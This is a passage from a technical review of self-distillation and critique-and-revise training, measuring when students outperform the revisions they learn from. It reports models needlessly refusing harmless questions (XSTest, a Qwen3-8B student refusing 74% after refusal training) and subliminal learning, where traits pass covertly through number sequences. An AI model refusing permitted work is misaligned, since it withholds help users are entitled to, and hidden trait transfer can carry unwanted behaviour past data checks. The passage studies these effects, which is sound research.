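| Fork: three good options | 40%, 20%, 10% | 76%, 19%, 5% | 45%, 32%, 23% |

The lower temperature fixes the lock but nearly always picks the same option at the fork. The training samples are safe at the lock and more varied at the fork. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the model gave less probability to unlikely tokens, and raising the temperature spread its choices over more of the likely ones. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than it made on single attempts.

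### Could better sampling settings replace the training?

In this example, a developer could get the same probabilities by applying the training settings directly to the original model. Zhang and colleagues at Apple therefore tried many temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Its accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained model scored 11.8 points above the highest of these results. They argue that no fixed setting can match training, because a fixed setting reweights the original probabilities by the same rule everywhere, while training can change them differently in different contexts. But the comparison mainly varied the temperature, so some untested combination of temperature and truncation might have narrowed the difference.

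A test with deliberately poor data makes it unlikely that the model was learning from correct programs. The researchers sampled training responses at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of them contained no usable code, and many others turned into gibberish halfway through. The model trained on these responses still reached 48.1%, provided that truncation removed unlikely tokens during testing. That was far better than its training data and 5.7 points better than before training.

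The explanation of this result is incomplete. A student that copied these samples perfectly would behave like the original model at a higher temperature, which didn't help in the temperature comparison. The gain may therefore depend on the student only partly learning the distribution, or on changes that carry over unevenly across contexts.

The method's results also vary with the setting. Training on Lee and Liang's unfiltered solutions may have done harm because they sampled them at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, but their models and training differed in other ways too. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated self-distillation for five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model. With Apple's sampling settings, accuracy on single attempts fell by about 2 points. With ordinary settings, it rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, but over 64 attempts the average number of structurally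 different correct programs fell from 12.8 to 8.5, and the share of problems solved at least once fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the test used the same sampling settings for every student, although the Apple method depends on choosing them well.

### Correct answers that make a model worse

Training on correct texts can still harm a model. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution to the problem. They made two training sets of 800 correct responses from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which solved the problems unaided for one set and saw a solution first for the other.

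| Model | Typical length of training responses | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Trained on unaided responses | 12,000 tokens | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Trained on responses written with a solution in view | 2,000 tokens | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Training on the unaided responses had little effect, as expected, because they were close to the model's own distribution. Training on the others made the model write as if it already knew the solution. In a separate comparison on 100 problems, words that express doubt or prompt a check, such as "wait" and "maybe", appeared about 180 times per response when the model worked unaided but only 9 times when it could see a full solution. Kim and colleagues argue that a model needs to express such doubt to catch its mistakes when it has no solution to follow.

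The two sets also differ greatly in length, so the missing doubts may not explain the whole loss. In a more direct test, the researchers penalised words of doubt during ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but the penalty also shortened the responses, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of the reasoning that follows it.

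The harm depended on how varied the problems were. Earlier work had found that the same kind of self-distillation made responses in chemistry shorter and more accurate, but the training and test questions came from the same six types. With up to 128 mathematics problems, the method quickly raised the score on the training problems but still lowered accuracy on new competition problems, where the model could no longer rely on a familiar solution.

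## Critique and revision as a teacher

A model can also teach itself without seeing correct solutions, if a developer gives it instructions and extra steps for improving its answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used critique-and-revise to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They began with a helpful model, which they had trained on human ratings of helpfulness but not of harmlessness. Their procedure had five steps:

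1. Give the helpful model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and sample an answer.
2. Draw one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer under that principle, for instance by pointing out anything unethical or illegal.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer without these faults.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rewritten answer, with a newly drawn principle each time, until there are four revisions.
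5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and the revisions from all four rounds, leaving out the first answers, the principles and the critiques.

All the sampling used temperature 1. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put examples of both in its prompt. They got about 731,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts. They mixed in about 271,000 ordinary answers from the helpful model to keep the student helpful, then trained the student for one pass through the data. A second stage used reinforcement learning and did not train on the revisions.

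### What the student has to learn

The teacher is the helpful model together with the principles, the examples and the extra steps. Producing a fourth revision takes nine calls to the model, one for the first answer and two for each round of critique and revision. The student gets only the prompt and must answer in one step. If it succeeds, training has amortised the extra instructions and steps by building their effect into the student's parameters.

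Bai and colleagues made the student by fine-tuning the pretrained model from before the helpfulness training, rather than the helpful model that wrote the revisions. "The model before training" can therefore mean either model. People who compared the models' answers found the student more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model, and more harmless but less helpful than the helpful model.

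### Repair and damage

Suppose that 60% of the first answers are acceptable. Revision repairs half of the unacceptable ones but spoils 5% of the acceptable ones. The share of acceptable revisions is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

A student that reproduces the revisions perfectly gives acceptable answers 77% of the time. This is 17 points above the rate of the model that wrote the first answers, but the student has not corrected any errors in its training data. It would have to score above 77% to outperform its teacher.

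In general, let *a* be the share of acceptable first answers, *r* the share of unacceptable answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of acceptable answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *ad*, or equivalently *a* < *r*/(*r* + *d*).

With *r* = 50% and *d* = 5%, the break-even point is about 91%.

| First answers acceptable | Revisions acceptable | Change |
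|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | +39 points |
| 60% | 77% | +17 points |
| 80% | 86% | +6 points |
| 95% | 93% | −2 points |

The same skill at revising thus helps a poor model a lot and makes a very good one slightly worse. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced this way of splitting self-correction into keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended it to repeated revision. If *r* and *d* stay the same in every round, the share of acceptable answers after *t* rounds is

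*U* − (1 − *d* − *r*)ᵗ(*U* − *a*), with *U* = *r*/(*r* + *d*).

The limit *U* is also the break-even point. In the example, the share of good answers rises from 60% to 77%, then 85%, 88% and 90%, and never passes 91%. If revision never spoiled a good answer, the limit would be 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision, and their predictions for later rounds closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They asked the models the same question again, without a principle or a written critique, so the rates for critique-and-revise may behave differently. The rates could also change between rounds if some answers are much harder to repair than others. For example, if the first round repairs every answer the model can repair, the second has little left to fix except the answers the first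 one spoiled.

Training on all four rounds also makes the training data worse on average than the teacher's best output. In the example, an average of 85% of revisions are acceptable across the four rounds, but 90% are acceptable in the fourth. A student that scores 87% has outperformed its training data without matching the full procedure.

### Wrong critiques and good revisions

Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model (52 billion parameters) and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little.

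In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives advice. After the first critique, it advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second revision adds that stealing is illegal. The next two critiques are mistaken, but the revisions that follow are still acceptable. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does, and the model writes another harmless version that adds a warning about harm to others. The fourth is that the answer is too intense for young children, although nobody has mentioned children, and the model writes a shorter, milder version.

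One reason is that the revision request already includes the instruction to remove harmful content, so the model can do this whatever the critique contains. Bai and colleagues tested this by skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful, but made almost no difference for large models.

Mistaken critiques also do less harm when many different answers are acceptable. A refusal can mention the law, the victims or neither, so acting on a mistaken critique rarely ruins it. But in mathematics, a false objection to a correct solution can lead the model away from the only right answer. The prompts were also chosen to draw out harmful answers, so few first answers were harmless to begin with. If only 20% of first answers are acceptable and revision repairs 80% of the rest, revision would help even if it spoiled half of the acceptable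 ones.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, found that misleading critiques are worse than none on some tasks. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised answers by Phi-4 (14 billion), which then revised them. To study the quality of the critiques, the researchers searched each question's critiques for one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one (the "best" critique) or a right answer into a wrong one (the "worst"), and reused it for all of Phi-4's attempts at that question. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right.

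| Critique | Graduate-level science questions | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, first answers only | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| A separate critique of each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| Best critique, reused | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Worst critique, reused | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, the worst critiques also did slightly more harm than good with two, eight or sixteen attempts, but not with one. On the instruction task, even the worst critiques were far better than none. In the comparison without critiques, the model had no chance to reread its answer, so part of the gain on this task may come from rereading.

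### Why scores for the revisions don't settle the question

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict how much people would like an answer. Each revision raised the harmlessness score, as intended, but lowered the helpfulness score. The researchers also warn that high preference-model scores are less reliable.

These scores describe the training data, not the student. To evaluate the student, Bai and colleagues had people talk to two models at a time and choose the better response, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The comparisons included the helpful model and models trained on human feedback, but not the critique-and-revise procedure itself. The student was more harmless than the helpful model, but the results don't show whether it did better or worse than the revisions.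 The researchers could have tested this by running the full procedure on new prompts and having the same people compare its revisions with the student's answers.

### Students compared with their teachers

Other studies have compared students directly with teachers that use extra steps or information. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to give in one step the answers that they had previously reached in several. In one case, the teacher rephrased the question before answering it, and in another, it first removed misleading opinions from the question. The table below gives the scores from Athina AI's summary of the study, which has the same title. However, The Decoder reported that the training failed for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

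In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied a more elaborate teacher for competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B wrote many separate solutions, combined small groups of them into new ones, and repeated the combining until one solution remained. The student was the same model, fine-tuned to write the whole transcript in one go. It could therefore write intermediate solutions before its final answer, unlike a student in critique-and-revise, which must give the final answer directly.

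*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses as its teacher the current model with feedback on its last attempt at a programming problem. The feedback consists of error messages from real tests and, if the model has already solved the problem in another attempt, that solution. The teacher goes through the student's attempt token by token and gives its own probabilities for what should come next, rather than writing a new program. The student is the same model without the feedback, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a student on complete, successful programs that the original teacher had written.

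| Teacher and task | Model before training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: rephrases questions about coin flips | – | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Yu and colleagues: removes misleading opinions | – | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Gai and colleagues: 85 calls per mathematics problem | About 31% | 43.6% | About 36% |
| Hübotter and colleagues: fine-tuning on the teacher's programs | 27.9% | 42.5% | 42.7% |
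| Hübotter and colleagues: learning the teacher's probabilities | 27.9% | 42.5% | 48.3% |

In Gai and colleagues' experiments, how much the student learned from the teacher depended on the size of the procedure. With small trees of solutions, the student kept most of the teacher's gain. As the trees grew, the teacher kept improving but the student didn't, and the student got much worse once the solutions had to be combined in three successive rounds. Fine-tuning more of the student's parameters hardly helped, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher built from the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

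Gai and colleagues found the same pattern with very small networks that solved puzzles or completed strings of brackets. More training data and longer training didn't close the gap, while larger students and simpler procedures narrowed it. In one simpler procedure, the model deleted its last four tokens whenever a checker found a mistake. On familiar data, the student came within 3 points of a teacher with a perfect checker, but it remained 19 points behind on unfamiliar data.

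They also proved that some procedures can't fit into a single step. Their example is checking whether a network of one-way roads leads from one town to another. A model can easily check whether one road exists, and a program that calls it repeatedly can search the whole map. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a student with a fixed number of layers and only a short written chain of reasoning can't do this for every map. The limit is on computation, so more examples of successful searches wouldn't remove it.

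Critique-and-revise uses far fewer calls than the largest trees, and refusing a request for help with a burglary probably doesn't require a long search. The student may therefore learn most of what the teacher does. Revisions that depend on a long calculation would be harder to learn, because the student has to reach the result without the intermediate steps.

In Hübotter and colleagues' work, the fine-tuned student almost exactly matched its teacher, as successful amortisation would predict. The student that learned from the teacher's probabilities beat the teacher's 42.5%, but that was the teacher's score before training began. As the student improved, its new attempts gave the teacher new error messages and more correct solutions. The student reached 48.8% even when the teacher's parameters stayed fixed. Throughout, the tests supplied outside information, which a model lacks when it only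 criticises itself.

Another of their results is less encouraging for revision, where a model always sees its own earlier answer. When the teacher could also see the student's failed program, its own programs produced the same test result as the failed one 30% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. The student then reached only 44.5%.

Better teachers don't necessarily produce better students. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team trained students on teachers' answers to questions about long documents. The strongest teacher scored 27.0% and its student scored 19.7%, while a teacher that scored 23.9% produced a student that scored 22.8%. The team also found that the teachers' original reasoning was better training data than a polished version of it. The students could still read the documents, so this experiment doesn't test amortisation, but it suggests that revising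 a text can make it better for readers but less useful for training.

### Students compared only with other models

Most experiments on learning from critiques don't compare the student with the revised answers. Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4, without showing it a critique, to match the probabilities it gave when it could see one. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision and that a further check judged useful, so the method needed true answers. On the instruction task, training raised the model's average score from 61.6% to 68.7% at its best point. In their earlier experiment without training, one round of critique and revision had raised it from the same starting score to 72.1%. The student seems to have kept about two thirds of that gain, but this estimate is rough because the critic and the sampling settings differed. In a separate experiment on science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base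 learned from critiques by a smaller Qwen model. Its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared different kinds of feedback from a separate critic. Critiques that followed the model's reasoning step by step gave the best results, 5.3 points better than showing the teacher a reference solution. A critique of one step changes the teacher's probabilities mainly at the mistake, while a reference solution changes them almost everywhere because it words even the correct steps differently. Since the paper compares training methods, it shows which critiques are easiest to learn from but not how much of their benefit the student kept.

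Feedback can also be too vague to help. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), models that made one attempt per problem got worse when the teacher received only the raw feedback, which often showed that an attempt had failed but not why. Having the teacher first identify the cause and keep a list of lessons from earlier failures recovered much of the loss. This study also compares training methods with one another.

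In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), the student itself wrote the feedback for its teacher, which makes the experiment more like critique and revision. With the best settings, the student learned as much of the new task as it did with the best supervised fine-tuning, and it lost none of its earlier abilities. But the instructions for writing the feedback mention a reference answer, so the student may have had help that a model criticising itself unaided would lack. The experiment again compared the method with another training method, not with the answers that the teacher would have written.

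In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated Anthropic's procedure with the much smaller Llama 3-8B. The model learned from about 10,000 final revisions, then from 5,000 pairs of its own answers in which GPT-4o had chosen the less harmful one. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, while the score for ordinary conversation fell by about 10%. Both figures compare the final model with the model before the first revision stage, so they don't show how the student compares with its revisions or how much of the change came from GPT-4o's choices.

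The trained model also tended to end its answers by repeating the same polite sentences. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which ended in repeated emojis. The student had learned a recurring flaw from its training data and made it worse. Zhang also blames the model's small size, but didn't train a larger one to check.

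## Which conditions hold for a model trained on its own revisions

A student that learns from revised answers can outperform them only if it gives acceptable answers to prompts where revision failed. This depends mostly on how the errors are distributed and how the student learns. The quality of the revisions depends on what the teacher adds to the first answer.

An error here is an unacceptable revision, such as one that still helps with something harmful or one that needlessly refuses a harmless request. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, the model revised only its answers to prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the student also learned from ordinary answers to other prompts.

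### Scattered errors

Errors cancel only if they vary among similar examples. In critique-and-revise, they can vary because Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and drew one of 16 principles at random in each round. Suppose a user asks for a joke that demeans immigrants. A critique based on a principle about racism would remove the joke, but one based on a principle about illegal acts may leave it in place, so whether revision fails depends partly on which principle is drawn.

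Drawing principles at random doesn't help if the model misreads all of them in the same way, for instance by treating any mention of drugs as harmful. Many of the 16 principles are also similar to one another. Each of the four revisions of an answer starts from the previous version, so they aren't independent attempts.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary by giving 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of response (a refusal, a partial answer or a full one). The rest got the same kind all 20 times. Much of this consistency is welcome, since the models refused about 79% to 93% of the time, but it leaves little variation to average over. The variation was greatest where the rules are unclear.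 Of the requests that involved copyrighted text, 89% had fewer than 16 matching responses out of 20, compared with none of the requests about self-harm.

Models also repeat mistakes on questions that have right answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gave in all 15 samples. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models grow, a larger share of their errors is therefore systematic.

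Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. He used models that can answer with or without written reasoning. These are his results for Qwen3-32B:

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, free answers | 30% | 49% |
| Graduate-level science, four options | 61% | 74% |

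If wrong answers in the science test were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would be 33%. Reasoning made errors less common but more alike. All three studies examined direct answers instead of revisions, so they suggest only indirectly that some errors in revisions are scattered and many are not.

### Acceptable revisions in the majority

Even when errors vary, averaging helps only if the most common revision for each kind of prompt is acceptable. "Most common" has to refer to the kind of response, such as a refusal with an explanation, because exact wording almost never repeats.

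Plainly harmful requests probably meet this condition, since the first revision usually removed most of the harm in Bai and colleagues' samples. Borderline requests may not, such as one for copyrighted material in Larsen's experiment that got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. A student that learned the most common response would partly answer that request, which is wrong if the developer wants a refusal.

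López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, ran an experiment similar to critique-and-revise but without critiques. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts that asked for political manipulation, along with an instruction to refuse. A separate safety model checked the responses, and a copy of Qwen3-8B then learned from the accepted refusals without seeing the instruction. With one attempt per prompt, 19.9% of the prompts produced no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with increasingly firm instructions reduced this to 0.2%. The firmer instructions may have caused the drop, so the result doesn't show that refusal was already the most common response to the difficult prompts.

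Training on its own revisions is less likely to help a model with difficult questions that have one right answer. According to Althoubi, Bahuguna (2026) tested majority voting on graduate-level science questions and found that it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another. A model that revises its answers to such questions and trains on the results could easily reinforce its mistakes.

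### Expansion among paraphrases

Expansion requires wrongly revised prompts to have many correctly revised neighbours, and the natural neighbours of a text prompt are its paraphrases. Suppose the training data contain 100 differently worded questions about the safe dose of a common painkiller, all of which deserve an answer. The table compares a revision procedure that makes occasional mistakes with one that refuses every medical question.

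| | Occasional slips | Refusal of every medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions wrongly refused | 10 | 100 |
| Revisions a student contradicts if it answers all 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Revisions a student contradicts if it refuses all 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Behaviour that training favours | Answering | Refusing |

In the second case, every paraphrase of a medical question is another medical question, so the errors have no correctly revised neighbours. The ordinary answers in the training data could still supply correct neighbours if enough of them answer medical questions.

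Real refusals include both patterns. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that models refuse harmless questions bordering on sensitive topics at average rates of 16.3% for hate and discrimination and 13.3% for sensitive history and politics, but only 2.5% for unethical behaviour. The errors cluster by topic, but models answered most questions even in the worst topic. A particular model could still refuse everything on a narrower subject, which these averages would not show. An older model, Llama 2, showed this pattern when given 25 questions that mention violence or crime in a safe setting such as a video game. It fully refused 24 and partly refused the other.

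Wording also matters more for some tasks than for others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that rephrasing the instructions changed how often models refused to judge whether a text was offensive, but made little or no difference when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the rephrased instructions also pressed the model harder to answer, so they were not pure paraphrases.

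Lang and colleagues showed that a developer can estimate expansion by generating paraphrases, but they measured it on film reviews. Whether expansion holds for a model's own revisions is unknown. It plausibly holds for occasional slips, but by definition it fails for an error the model makes in every revision.

### Separation of prompts that look alike

Treating similar prompts alike is safe only if they need the same answer. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a program, but replacing "Python process" with "person" makes it a request for help with murder.

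*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from such pairs. It has 250 safe questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful questions that differ from the safe ones as little as possible. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to excessive sensitivity to particular words. For instance, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, even though it usually recognised that such questions had a safe setting.

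Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six production models prompts from ten public collections in August 2026 and found that the models had little room to improve on the classic tests of needless refusal. Excluding the openly harmful prompts, each model still refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some attempts but not on others.

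Training a model on its own refusals can undo this progress. Before training, the Qwen3-8B model of López-Ávila and colleagues refused 2% of XSTest's safe questions. After training only on refusals of political manipulation, it refused 74%. The same training cut its rate of unsafe responses on three general tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would therefore have seen an almost perfect result.

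To fix this, the researchers wrote harmless prompts that resembled the harmful political ones but deserved an answer. They penalised the student for departing from the original model's behaviour on about 5,000 such harmless prompts. On 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the student's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless prompts, but only from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful ones.

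A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by refusing too little. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to give psychologically informed refusals. The trained model refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe questions, but its refusal rate on the harmful ones fell from 59% to 17%.

The wording of the training answers also affects separation. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on a single stock refusal, on 15 differently worded refusals, and on explanations without any refusal sentence. Training on the stock refusal led to the most needless refusals, and training on explanations alone led to the fewest. Bai and colleagues' revisions were rarely evasive and usually explained their objections, which should help separation.

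Separation therefore holds for true paraphrases, which keep the user's purpose. It fails if the student groups prompts by vocabulary, so a developer who adds a consistency penalty must choose carefully which prompts to treat as neighbours.

### A student that doesn't fit the errors

A student can outperform its revisions only if it doesn't learn some of the wrong ones. Bai and colleagues' largest student had 52 billion parameters, more than enough to memorise many of them. But it saw each text only once in training, so it had little chance to do so.

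Each prompt, however, appeared with four revisions. If the model misread a prompt in the first round and never corrected the mistake, the student trained on that mistake four times in a single pass. Mistakes shared by many prompts appeared even more often. Burns and colleagues' students often copied their teachers' error patterns before finishing one pass through the data, so a single pass offers little protection against systematic errors.

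Choosing when to stop is also harder than for a classifier, because the result can't be measured with one number. López-Ávila and colleagues trained for up to 12 passes and saved the model after each. Later versions sometimes refused fewer harmless prompts but gave more harmful responses. The best stopping point depends on how the developer weighs these two errors, and finding it requires trustworthy grades for both harmful and harmless prompts.

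The condition that the student does not learn the mistakes in its training data is partly met. Short training limits the memorisation of individual mistakes, but nothing in the procedure keeps the student from learning a mistake that the revisions make consistently.

### A student that differs from its teacher

Many accounts of weak-to-strong generalization attribute the student's gain to features or knowledge that the teacher lacks. In critique-and-revise, the student and teacher usually come from the same pretrained model, so they share their features and most of their knowledge. The misfit and discrepancy accounts therefore give little reason to expect a gain. The student has less computation per answer than the teacher, but this makes good revisions harder to reproduce as well as bad ones.

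A shared starting point can even transmit traits that no reader would notice in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment, which has four steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, that tells it to love cats. This is the teacher.
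2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal, although its training examples contain only numbers. In their version of the experiment, Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 examples. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT instead, it reached 97.9%.

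Transfer is much weaker when the teacher and student are different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model fine-tuned to count letters in words. A copy of the original model trained on this teacher's answers to other prompts, and its letter-counting accuracy rose 32.5 points to 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on such answers stayed at about 9.5%, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

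One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a direction similar to the one that gave the teacher its trait. Under this explanation, only a model with nearly the same internal structure as the teacher would connect the same small changes in output with the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes this kind of argument and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

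The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's parameters, and not when they trained all the parameters. When they trained the student with Qwen's default system prompt but removed the prompt during testing, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but found essentially none in Ministral. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits that did transfer faded only slowly along chains of students, each trained on the previous one's outputs.

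These experiments raise the possibility that a student picks up some of its teacher's habits even if the developer removes every visibly bad revision, though none of them used critiques and revisions. Bai and colleagues' teacher was a model that readily helped with harmful requests, the habit their training was meant to remove.

Similarity between teacher and student also has an advantage, because a model may absorb its own style of answer with fewer side effects. In one comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to harmless prompts with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself. Needless refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, though checking the answers may explain part of this improvement. But a student that starts from the same model as its teacher does not meet the condition for correcting the teacher's errors.

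### Extra information in the teacher

The revisions can improve on the first answers only if the written principles and the extra steps add something useful.

The evidence for written instructions is strong. With the instruction to refuse, Qwen3-8B gave an acceptable refusal to about 80% of López-Ávila and colleagues' prompts in one attempt. Without the instruction, the untrained model refused 9.5% of similar prompts, while the student from the run with repeated attempts refused 84.8%. Training therefore reproduced most of the instruction's effect. But the student did not outperform its training data, because every example was a refusal that had passed the check.

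The evidence that models can find their own mistakes is weaker. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. Across 2,017 faulty solutions, average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

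The same models could often repair a mistake when their stated confidence in it was lowered. Theron replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue. It then reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when he set the confidence to 95%. But when he set the confidence to 10% at correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points.

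This result is consistent with the mistaken critiques in Constitutional AI. Asking a model to identify how its answer is harmful presupposes that the answer is harmful, so the request adds doubt whether or not the model has noticed a problem. That helps when most first answers are bad, but on ordinary questions it could make answers worse overall.

Models also respond differently to their own mistakes than to a user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of this difference. A request for critique may have a similar effect, because it interrupts the answer and prompts the model to re-examine it.

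Inserted errors are easier to study than natural ones, but may also be easier to spot. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models could therefore have caught some of the mistakes they had missed, but most went undetected even when presented as someone else's.

Self-correction may also help less as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models no longer make the shallow errors, only deeper ones. The models in these studies are far behind the best ones of late 2026. Training on long written reasoning, which contains many more self-corrections, may have reduced the difference that Tsui measured.

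Judging harm may be easier than finding a mistake in mathematics. Bai and colleagues found that models chose the better of two responses well over 90% of the time in 221 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But comparing two responses is easier than finding the fault in one. These comparisons were also easy enough that the researchers wrote a harder set.

Criticism from a different model could supply information that self-criticism lacks. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. A separate critic would also weaken the objection that the student and its teacher share blind spots.

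### Verdicts

| Condition | Meaning for prompts and revisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | Another sample or principle would often have given an acceptable revision | Partly met: sampling adds variety, but many errors recur |
| Acceptable majority | The most common kind of revision is acceptable for each kind of prompt | Partly met: likely for plainly harmful requests, doubtful for borderline or difficult ones |
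| Expansion | Wrongly revised prompts have many correctly revised paraphrases | Unknown: plausible for slips, false for blanket errors |
| Separation | Prompts that the student treats alike need the same answer | Partly met: true for paraphrases, false for prompts that only share words |
| Errors not fitted | The student doesn't learn the wrong revisions | Partly met: one pass limits memorisation but not the learning of patterns |
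| Different student | The student has knowledge or features that the teacher lacks | Unmet when both come from the same pretrained model |
| Extra information | The principles and added steps improve the answers | Met for principles, partly met for self-criticism |

Only the last condition is needed for a student to outperform the model that wrote the first answers, provided that the student can learn what the teacher adds. The others affect the student's chance of outperforming the revisions. They don't all have to hold, because the theories describe different ways a student can improve on its teacher. For instance, if the errors are scattered and most revisions are acceptable, averaging can work even though the student and teacher share a pretrained model.

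### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could show which of these explanations applies. The researchers would first collect prompts of several kinds, including harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and ordinary questions. They would set some prompts aside for testing, and keep all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split so that the student couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar question. The work would then have four parts:

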